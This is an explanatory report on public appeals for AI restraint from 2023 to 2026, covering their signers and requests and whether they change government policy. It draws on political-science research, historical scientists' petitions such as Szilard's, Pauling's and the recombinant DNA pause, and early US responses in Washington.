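# Public appeals for AI restraint: their effect on governments, and whether safety arguments serve established firms and security agencies

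## What have the public appeals for AI restraint asked for, and who signed them?

Since March 2023, scientists, public figures, AI company employees and company heads have signed a series of public appeals (open letters, statements or petitions) for limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the appeals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies build.

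The appeals raise two questions. The first is whether they have changed what governments do. The second is whether safety arguments, whatever their merits, protect the leading companies or enlarge the powers of security agencies. In economics, an incumbent is a firm already established in a market, as opposed to an entrant trying to join it. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers regulation towards private benefit and away from the public's. The two questions are connected because an appeal is less persuasive when its audience thinks the signers will profit from what it asks for.

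### The five main appeals

The first of these appeals was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. Two months later another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, announced a one-sentence statement in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Two more appeals followed in the autumn of 2025. Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly with the press release *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, about AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, on 22 October, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In July 2026 employees of the AI companies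 themselves signed Pacing the Frontier, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

| Appeal and date | Organiser | Signers | Core request, in its own words | Kind of request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Giant AI Experiments, 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | 31,810 on the organiser's page; researchers, people in industry, the general public | "pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system stronger than GPT-4 | Stop for a time |
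| Statement on AI Risk, 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | More than 350 at launch; AI scientists, company heads, other academics | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | Treat a risk as a priority |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 22 September 2025 | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI | Over 200 people and 70 organisations at launch; former heads of state, Nobel laureates, some company staff | "an international agreement on red lines for AI" | Prohibit (particular uses, to be agreed) |
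| Statement on Superintelligence, 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | From about 32,000 soon after launch to 134,015; scientists, clergy, politicians, celebrities, the general public | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | Prohibit until conditions are met |
| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | AI company employees, with two supporting nonprofits | 1,134 at launch; all employees of AI companies | "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" | Build the means of slowing later |

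The totals deserve some caution, especially for the two petitions that anyone could sign. False names got onto the pause letter's list in its first days, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said publicly that he had not signed. For its own statement two months later, the Center for AI Safety confirmed signers by email or personal contact, and the Red Lines organisers review every submission before publishing it. Published counts also differ. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), by two MIT students, reports over 50,000 signatures on the pause letter within two months, well above the institute's own figure.

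The Superintelligence statement had 32,214 signatures when thezvi noted the total in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The statement's own site later listed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. These totals measure how widely the statement spread, but they are weak evidence of expert opinion. The named signers matter more for that.

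### Four kinds of request

The signers of the pause letter first asked AI companies for a public, verifiable pause covering every key developer. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium only if the companies could not quickly agree on a pause. The request used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as its benchmark. During the six-month pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols. The letter also listed many measures for governments to adopt, from new regulators to liability for harm. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers denied that they wanted to ban all AI research or withdraw products already on sale.

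The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* places the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no proposal, addressee or deadline. The organisers said they wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously.

The signers of the Superintelligence statement asked for much more than a six-month delay. They called for a prohibition with no end date, to be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Some of them resist the word "ban". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, called the statement a proposal to require adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). That description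 understates how much the signers asked for, even if the prohibition applies to systems that nobody has yet built.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is closest to this kind, though its prohibitions would be permanent and would apply to particular uses and behaviours of AI. Its signers asked governments to agree on them by the end of 2026. On the campaign's website, the organisers give handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system as one example, but add that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific line. Diplomats and scientists would have to work out what the prohibitions cover.

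Pacing the Frontier asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI progress without stopping it so that safeguards can keep up. The signers did not ask anyone to start pacing now. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, perhaps faster than people can understand or control them. They argued that competition stops any single company or country from slowing down alone. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports an objection from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, that the companies could just stop.

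### Outsiders and insiders

Outsiders, such as academics and public figures, have different things at stake from insiders, who run AI companies or work for them. The public saw the pause letter as mostly an outsiders' document. Its organisers had approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks beforehand, but press coverage focused on a few names, such as Elon Musk and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute.

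AI company heads joined the appeals by signing the one-sentence statement of May 2023. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed at launch, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did professors of climate science and pandemics, but Meta's leaders did not.

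None of those three chief executives appears among the signers the Future of Life Institute highlighted for its Superintelligence statement. Those signers have a political breadth that the earlier lists lacked. They include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Red Lines list is more mixed. Most of its signers are statesmen, laureates and academics, but it also includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Several legislators who write AI law signed too, among them the California state senator Scott Wiener and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament.

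Only insiders could sign Pacing the Frontier. A launch-day copy of the list, posted online by akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, so nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao all signed. Support was thinner among rank-and-file employees. thezvi reproduces a count from the first evening that compares the number of signers with each company's headcount on LinkedIn. It lists 546 signers at Anthropic (almost one employee in ten), 350 at OpenAI (about one in thirty) and 199 at Google and DeepMind combined (roughly one in fifty).

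These rates are rough because LinkedIn totals include many people who do no AI research, and the list was still growing. But Anthropic's lead is too large for those problems to explain. Employees of Musk's company xAI were conspicuously absent from the list.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed Pacing the Frontier as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The appeal therefore should not be read as a staff revolt. Two outside nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also helped, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

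Across the five appeals, company heads signed texts that required no immediate sacrifice from them. They endorsed a priority and a future option, but mostly did not sign the calls for a dated pause or an open-ended prohibition. This pattern could reflect self-interest, as someone who suspects capture would conclude. It fits equally well with a sincere belief that slowing alone only hands the lead to a rival, as Pacing the Frontier argues. Five cases are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

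### What signers said they wanted

A signature shows that someone accepted an appeal's text, but it is much weaker evidence of what they expected the appeal to achieve. The best evidence of signers' expectations concerns the pause letter. In April and May 2023, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 of its early signers, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Struckman and Kupiec give no exact tally, but they report that nobody they spoke to was strongly confident that a pause was realistic.

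The signers did not all agree with the text either. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Most signers did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears and worried more about misinformation, lost jobs or the concentration of power in a few companies. They shared a sense that AI development was moving too fast and that somebody should say so in public.

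The signatories hoped to reach three audiences. Some wanted to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down in a race that none of them could leave on its own. Others wanted to reach regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Many just wanted the public to pay attention. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected, said he would be happy with the attention and the proposed regulations even if the moratorium failed.

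This was a student course paper without peer review, and its respondents were self-selected. The interviews also began about a month after the letter, when no laboratory had paused, and people tend to remember having lower hopes once an outcome looks unlikely. Still, if most signers wanted the letter to draw attention, what regulators did next is a better test of whether it worked than whether a pause followed.

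Pacing the Frontier asks only for preparation for a possible slowdown, so people with very different views could sign it, as their own explanations show. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao believed that survival already depended on coordinating to slow down. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, wanted the trust and infrastructure in place for a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, promised to fight any permanent pause.

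### The rival letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, four days before Pacing the Frontier, technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter with a very different emphasis. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers called on policymakers to promote open-weight models as a key to American technological leadership. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 initial corporate signers, including Palantir, and described the letter as a warning to Washington against over-restricting the technology.

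Meta signed the letter at launch. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic did not sign. The programmer Simon Willison noted that it published its own position three days after the letter. In that statement, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, but warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

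OpenAI backed both letters within a week, while Anthropic backed only Pacing the Frontier. Meta's chief scientist signed that letter on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". A company can consistently support both letters if it favours open models today but wants the means to slow frontier development later. The two positions are still in some tension, because nobody can recall a model's parameters once they are public.

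Critics read letters like Pacing the Frontier as attempts by established AI companies to keep out competitors, a charge that The Next Web called unproven. The open-weights letter is weak evidence against that charge. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell closed models and would gain from rules that hampered open ones, yet two of the three signed in favour of openness. However, signing a popular letter late requires little sacrifice from a company.

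## How can an appeal change what a government does, and when did earlier ones?

An appeal has no legal force and no official has to answer one, so its effect on government depends on what officials do in response. They may start paying attention to a neglected issue, learn what experts believe, learn what voters want, or use the appeal in an argument they were already having with colleagues. Political scientists have studied all four routes, mostly through petitions, lobbying and protest on subjects unrelated to AI.

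### Putting an issue on the agenda

A government's agenda is the short list of issues that its officials are seriously working on. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how an issue gets onto that list. He described three mostly separate streams of activity. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or a worrying new statistic. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and drop the ones that look unworkable or too expensive. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in the public mood.

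The three streams occasionally meet, at a moment Kingdon called a policy window. While it is open, an issue that has been stuck for years can move quickly. Much depends on the people he called policy entrepreneurs, who put their time and reputation behind a favourite proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to.

An appeal mostly affects the problem stream, by getting a risk into the news, though it may also slightly affect the politics stream if it shows a change of mood. It adds almost nothing to the policy stream unless the signers bring a worked-out proposal. So on Kingdon's account, the same letter could achieve nothing in one year and a good deal in another, depending on whether a usable proposal and willing politicians are available. The theory's weakness is that it fits almost any outcome afterwards, because an analyst can nearly always find a window that was open once a law has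 passed.

A petition can gain Parliament's attention quickly without securing everything it asks for. On 27 March 2017 Katie Price, a media personality, petitioned Parliament for a specific offence of online abuse and a register of offenders. According to the timeline in *Between Political Elites and Everyday Politics* (2021), the petition passed 10,000 signatures the next day, enough for a government response, and 100,000 the day after that, enough for MPs to consider a debate. The House of Commons Petitions Committee later held inquiries into online abuse of disabled people and into online harms. But Parliament did not pass the Online Safety Act until 2023, and the Act contains no register of offenders. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) separates the question of why governments take up some issues from the question of why they then adopt some options.

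Some evidence suggests that the arguments that get an issue heard differ from those that get a law passed. The draft textbook chapter *Exploiting Information Power* describes a study by the sociologists Paul Burstein and Elizabeth Hirsh, who took a random sample of 60 policy proposals from the US Congress of 1989–90. Only 27 of the proposals got a hearing. Burstein and Hirsh read the testimony from all 66 hearings on them and compared the arguments with what happened to each proposal.

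Supporters spent much of their time on how important the problem was. Only a fifth of opponents mentioned its importance, while close to four-fifths claimed that the proposed solution would fail or backfire. Proposals were more likely to become law when supporters argued that they would work and when advocates brought more evidence, but arguments about the problem's importance were not correlated with success.

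That last result needs careful interpretation, because by the time a proposal reaches a hearing, somebody is already convinced that the problem matters. Still, it's awkward for anyone who organises an appeal about the size of a danger, since such an appeal may help to get a hearing but be of little use once the hearing starts.

### Informing legislators about expert opinion

Few legislators can judge a technical risk for themselves. A list of expert signatures can inform them, but only if experts are more likely to sign when the danger is real than when it isn't.

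Economists study this problem in signalling theory, which concerns when a listener should believe someone who knows more but has interests of their own. *Exploiting Information Power* gives the example of civil engineers who recommend a big programme of bridge repairs to a legislator. They know the state of the bridges, but they would profit from the repairs even if the bridges were sound, so their recommendation alone proves little. They become more believable if others can check their facts, or if a source the legislator already trusts agrees.

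Two other devices matter more for open letters. People believe advice that runs against the adviser's known leanings, which the chapter calls the Nixon-goes-to-China principle. If a lifelong anti-communist favours opening relations with communist China, the case for it is probably strong. People also believe a message that is painful to send, because someone who didn't mean it wouldn't send it.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much these differences can matter. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that strong action on AI is necessary. That is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. When she sees a signature, she should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that this person would sign if strong action were necessary, divided by the chance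 that they would sign if it were not:

new odds = old odds × (chance of signing if action is necessary ÷ chance of signing if it is not)

If 60% of a given group of experts would sign when strong action is necessary, and 40% would sign even when it isn't, the ratio is 1.5. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.25 by that ratio gives new odds of 0.375, which is a probability of 27% (0.375 divided by 1.375). The same calculation gives very different results for two other signers.

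| Signer | Would sign if action is necessary | Would sign if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Legislator's belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expert | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Insider for whom signing is costly | 50% | 10% | 5 | 56% |
| Someone who gains from regulation | 75% | 60% | 1.25 | 24% |

Of the three, the person who gains from regulation is the most likely to sign, so their signature gives a legislator the least information and changes the legislator's view only slightly.

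The same person can belong in either of the last two rows. An AI company employee who calls for a slowdown risks salary and share value if restraint would hurt the employer. If restraint would protect the employer's lead, the employee risks little by signing and may even gain financially. Even when every signer is sincere, a legislator therefore cannot weigh an insider's warning properly without judging who would profit from regulation.

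The signers of one letter have usually read the same arguments, and many know each other, so each added name gives the legislator less evidence than an independent signature would. Ten independent signatures from ordinary experts would raise her estimate from 20% to 94%, since each would multiply her odds by 1.5. If the ten would all have signed together or not at all, their signatures are worth no more than one. A letter with a thousand names might reasonably count as a handful of separate opinions. Refusals are also evidence: if 60% of experts would sign when action is necessary and 40% when it isn't, learning that one had declined should lower her estimate from 20% to about 14%. She almost never learns this, because appeals publish only the names of signers.

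*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, tested whether lobbyists influence legislators by supplying policy expertise. Four field experiments with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures found no effect. A lobbyist's briefing is very different from a public warning by the most famous people in a field, so the result doesn't rule out that the AI appeals could influence legislators through expert information. But it does make it harder to assume that such information changes votes. A legislator who has gone from 20% to 56% may still vote against a bill that she thinks won't work.

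### Showing legislators what voters want

Legislators who want to be re-elected have a reason to care how many voters feel strongly about an issue, whatever their own opinion of the experts. Researchers have tested this route, through voters, more directly than the others.

In 2011 campaigners in Michigan were pushing for a state law requiring public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. As part of the campaign, Daniel Bergan and Rick Cole of Michigan State University ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned state legislators to receive either no calls from constituents or a target of 22, 33 or 65. A consulting firm phoned constituents, briefly described the bill, and connected anyone who agreed to speak up to the legislator's office. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, reported that legislators assigned calls were 11 to 12 percentage points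 more likely to support the bill.

Getting calls had an effect, but getting more of them did not increase it. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely on most issues that a handful of calls is enough to have an effect. The effect did not vary detectably with the legislator's party or gender, or with how competitive the district was.

Bergan had already published a similar experiment in 2009, on a campaign for anti-smoking legislation in New Hampshire. A random group of state legislators received about three emails each. *Exploiting Information Power* reports that the emails made them about 20% more likely to vote the campaigners' way on two key votes but had no effect on procedural votes. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the increase as 20 percentage points.

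That is a huge effect for three emails, and I would hesitate to expect it elsewhere.

New Hampshire's legislature is not very professionalised, so its members may be unusually sensitive to a few messages. Both bills were also low-profile, and Bergan expects smaller effects on publicised and polarised issues, where legislators already know their party's position. His results therefore apply more to an obscure state bill about AI than to a national dispute over AI.

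Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave, of the University of Antwerp, studied a hotter issue. Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested which features of a protest persuade politicians. Between March and May 2015 they visited 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers and six party leaders, and showed each of them two fictional television reports about a demonstration for better treatment of asylum seekers. The reports differed in whether the marchers:

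- behaved peacefully or broke windows;
- had one clear demand or several;
- numbered about 500 or more than 5,000;
- planned to march again.

The politicians then rated from 0 to 10 how much the protest interested them, how far they agreed with it and whether they would act on it. A big crowd raised all three ratings by about 0.3 to 0.4 points, and a single clear demand did about the same. Peaceful behaviour raised agreement by 0.4 points but had no significant effect on interest or action. Plans for another march had at most a weak effect. Average agreement was 6.4 for a protest with all the favourable features and 5.3 for one with none.

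The politicians' existing views mattered far more. The model predicted agreement of 8.6 for the most sympathetic kind of politician and 2.4 for the least. But the features of the protest seemed to shift supporters and opponents of asylum seekers by similar amounts. Wouters and Walgrave also think that protests on newer issues have more room to change minds, which would help the AI appeals if true. However, they asked politicians what they might do a few minutes after showing them a clip, and nobody checked what the politicians did later.

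Signing a letter online also takes much less effort than marching or phoning a legislator's office, so it tells a politician less about how a person will vote. American legislators sometimes phone a random sample of the people who write to them to find out how much they care. In Britain, Matthews, in *The value of ‘between-election’ political participation*, found significant apathy and sometimes hostility towards parliamentary e-petitions among MPs. One of their worries was that petitions might undermine an MP's relationship with constituents. An international letter from scientists is an even weaker sign of what voters want, because most of its signers can't vote in any one legislator's district. It can influence legislators this way only if press coverage prompts voters to contact their representatives.

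### Giving allies something to cite

Some officials favour limits before any appeal appears but lack a way to persuade colleagues who think their concern is eccentric. Once an appeal is published, a minister or senator can cite its eminent signatories in a hearing or an internal memo, and those colleagues then have to explain why all the signatories are wrong. If enough colleagues give way, the official can propose a measure that would have looked odd a month earlier.

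Wouters and Walgrave note that social movement researchers regard elite allies as one of the most important factors in a movement's success, perhaps the most important. Campaigners seem to agree. For *E-petitioning Parliament*, Martin (2025) interviewed 16 people behind five British petitions on animal welfare, along with seven parliamentarians. The petitioners put more effort into winning over individual MPs than into reaching the official signature thresholds, and they valued those relationships beyond the petition itself. The study is small and covers one popular cause, and Martin did not set out to generalise from it. According to Discover Society's *Can you make a difference when you sign an e-petition?* (2019), which reports research on the British system between 2015 and 2017, a petition's effect on policy depends on the procedures that parliament attaches to it.

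This route is the best documented, since allies quote the appeal by name, but it is also the easiest to misread. An official who had already decided to act will cite whatever supports the decision, so a quotation in a speech may show only that the appeal was convenient.

### Nuclear weapons, 1945 and 1958

Scientists made appeals of this kind long before AI, and historians have since studied the archives on some of the older cases. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American atomic bomb project, wrote a petition to President Truman. He and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibility involved.

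Szilard and the other signers got nothing they asked for in the petition. The final version is dated 17 July, a day after the first successful test of the bomb. It went up the project's chain of command to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and had no sympathy with Szilard. Groves kept it until 1 August before sending it to the Secretary of War's office. The order to drop the bomb had gone out on 25 July, and there is no evidence that Truman ever saw the petition.

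Better delivery of the appeal might not have changed much. The historian Barton Bernstein has argued that senior officials had assumed for years that they would use the bomb once they had it, so they never really faced a decision about whether to use it. A panel of leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, had also advised in June that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The government had expert advice on both sides, and the advice it had requested supported what it already intended to do.

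Many of the same scientists did better a few months later. In the autumn of 1945, when the public knew about the bomb, they campaigned against a bill in Congress that they thought would give the military too much control over atomic energy. Senator Brien McMahon took up their cause, and in August 1946 Truman signed an act that put atomic energy under a civilian commission. In Kingdon's terms, the scientists now had a problem, a proposal and a willing politician, whereas in July 1945 they had only the problem.

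In January 1958 Linus Pauling, a chemist who had already won a Nobel Prize, and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists from dozens of countries. The signatories asked for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs, as a first step towards disarmament, and warned that radioactive fallout would harm people's health and future generations.

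The petition seemed to succeed fairly soon. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests in March 1958, the United States and Britain stopped that autumn, and an informal moratorium held until the Soviet Union broke it in September 1961. In August 1963 the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where the superpowers went on testing for decades. The treaty prevented most of the fallout that had alarmed the petition's signers but did little to slow the arms race.

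It is hard to say how much of this Pauling caused, because much else was happening. Fallout from an American test in 1954 had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and frightened people around the world. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then frightened both superpowers. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a long history of the movement against nuclear weapons, gives public pressure much of the credit. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian of the Cold War, connects the treaty to a wider settlement that kept nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Benjamin Greene, in his history of the debate under President Eisenhower, stresses the role of the White House's own scientific advisers, whom Eisenhower began to listen to seriously after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

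In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling and demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect signatures for the petition. He refused. Yet by the summer of 1963 President Kennedy needed Senate votes to ratify the treaty, and he turned to Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and leading campaigner against testing, to help rouse public support. Campaigners had pressed the government for a ban, and a president who wanted one then used their help to build support for it.

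### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

The clearest success was an appeal about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until the hazards had been assessed. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have put DNA from cancer-causing and other animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up a committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

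By most accounts, laboratories kept to the pause. The NIH set up its committee in October 1974, and about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, the following February. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. The NIH committee first met the day after the conference ended, and the agency issued its guidelines in June 1976.

Berg's group had several advantages that the signers of most appeals lack. They did this research themselves, so they could carry out much of their own request without waiting for a government. Berg had already held back one of his own experiments, a sacrifice that was strong evidence of his sincerity. The field was small and had hardly any commercial interests yet. The NIH could also enforce its guidelines by threatening to withdraw grants.

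Susan Wright's less flattering explanation, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), is that the scientists kept control of the issue by defining it narrowly, as one of laboratory safety. The Asilomar meeting left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. Fear of outside regulation certainly motivated some scientists. When members of Congress proposed binding laws in 1977 and 1978, many biologists lobbied against them, and none passed. A critic could fairly call this an early case of experts asking for rules that suited them, although the rules did slow their own work.

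### Autonomous weapons in 2015 and genome editing in 2019

The two most recent cases are too new for historians to have written much about them, but their dates are informative. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, which could select and attack targets without a person deciding. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers had signed it at launch, as had well-known figures such as Stephen Hawking.

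Governments had begun discussing such weapons at the UN in Geneva in May 2014, more than a year before the letter. Human Rights Watch had published a report calling for a ban in 2012, and a coalition of campaign groups had formed in 2013. In late 2016 states agreed to set up a formal group of experts, and in 2019 they adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles. Ten years after the letter there was still no treaty. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few military powers can block a ban, and several, including the United States and Russia, opposed one. The letter probably drew a lot of attention to the subject, but it is hard to find anything governments did afterwards that they weren't already on the way to doing.

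The genome editing appeal followed a scandal in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Their own children could inherit the change. In March 2019, Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in the journal *Nature* for a global moratorium on the clinical use of heritable editing. They wanted each country to promise not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, explained its reasons and had broad agreement in its own society.

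The NIH's director, Francis Collins, backed the call at once. In July 2019 the head of the World Health Organization urged regulators in every country not to allow such work until its implications had been properly considered. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. No country made the formal, time-limited promise the signers had described.

He Jiankui's experiment had caused an outcry four months before the appeal, and the World Health Organization had announced its own expert committee in December 2018. In a survey published in 2020, Françoise Baylis, one of the signers, and her colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a policy on heritable editing already prohibited it. Because so much agreement already existed, officials could easily endorse the appeal, and it had little left to change.

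### A four-part test of influence

These cases suggest four things to check before crediting an appeal with a government's action.

Timing is the first thing to check in a claim that an appeal led to a measure, because the appeal cannot have caused something officials had already settled on. The relevant date is when officials started work on the measure, not when they announced it. A long delay, such as the five years between Pauling's petition and the treaty, weakens the claim but does not rule it out.

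Citation means that officials refer to the appeal when they explain what they are doing. It is the strongest evidence of influence when it appears in private papers or early drafts, where officials have less reason to impress an audience, and weaker evidence in a speech that defends a finished decision. The absence of a citation proves little, because officials rarely list everything that influenced them.

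A government doing what an appeal asked is stronger evidence of the appeal's influence when the request was specific. Berg's group asked for a committee, guidelines and a meeting, and got all three. Officials who ignored the letter would have been unlikely to choose the same three measures.

The hardest part of showing that an appeal changed what a government did is usually ruling out other causes. The best check is a comparison with a place that felt the same shock or pressure but where nobody paid attention to the appeal. Such comparisons are rare, so researchers often have to judge whether the other causes would have been enough to produce the change without the appeal.

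| Appeal | Timing | Citation by officials | Match | Rival causes | Likely influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, 1945 | Too late | None | None | No measure to explain | None |
| Pauling, 1958 | Plausible | Mostly hostile | Partial | Many and strong | Some, through public opinion |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Within months | Direct response by the NIH | Close | Moderate | Strong |
| Autonomous weapons, 2015 | UN talks came first | Absent from the 2019 principles | Poor | Strong | Attention, little policy |
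| Genome editing, 2019 | Within months, but after the scandal | Backed by the NIH's director | Partial | Very strong | Slight |

The ratings in the last column are judgements, and someone who trusts Wittner's account of the test ban over Trachtenberg's would rate Pauling's appeal higher.

As with the legislator's calculation about signatures, a citation or a close match is good evidence of influence only if it would have been unlikely without the appeal. Vague appeals are therefore hard to assess. The signers of the 2023 statement asked for extinction risk to be a priority, and almost any AI safety measure would match that request, so a match is very weak evidence of influence. Most of the evidence has to come from timing and from what officials cited.

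## Have the appeals changed policy in Washington?

Washington came closest to binding restraint on frontier models in October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, when President Joe Biden imposed a reporting requirement. Donald Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office. The main federal response since then is a voluntary accord that Trump signed with six companies in September 2026. The appeals probably had some influence on both measures, but it is hard to say how much because officials also faced other pressures, especially in 2026.

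### 2023: hearings, promises and an executive order

The White House and lawmakers generally didn't acknowledge the pause letter at first, according to TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington*. Senator Gary Peters, who had led a hearing on AI that month, issued no statement. Senator Mike Rounds did respond, but he opposed the letter, according to Fortune (2023).

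When a reporter asked about the letter, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous autumn, already addressed a number of its concerns. She added that a "comprehensive process" on AI was under way. This matters for the timing test because, by her account, the administration's work began before the letter. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had also made AI a political subject independently of the letter.

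Attention grew quickly after that. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies. On 16 May a Senate subcommittee heard from Sam Altman and from Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who had signed the letter. The senators took the letter seriously and asked about the pause directly, but the proposal made no progress. Altman thought the letter framed the problem wrongly and proposed a licensing agency for the most capable models. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, wanted safeguards but opposed a halt because he thought America's adversaries would carry on.

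In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the White House that they would test models for security risks before release, include outsiders in the testing, guard the models against theft and develop ways to label AI-generated content. The government could not enforce these promises. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, called them "not nearly up to the task" in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023).

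The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, assessed its effect that September in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), listing congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and public support for a slowdown. But Marcus said in the same press release that "no new laws have passed", and no leading laboratory had paused either. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had wanted to make people feel safe discussing one. He also credited the letter with bringing about hearings in the Senate. That claim is too strong, because Peters's hearing came before the letter, though the letter may well have given later hearings their subject.

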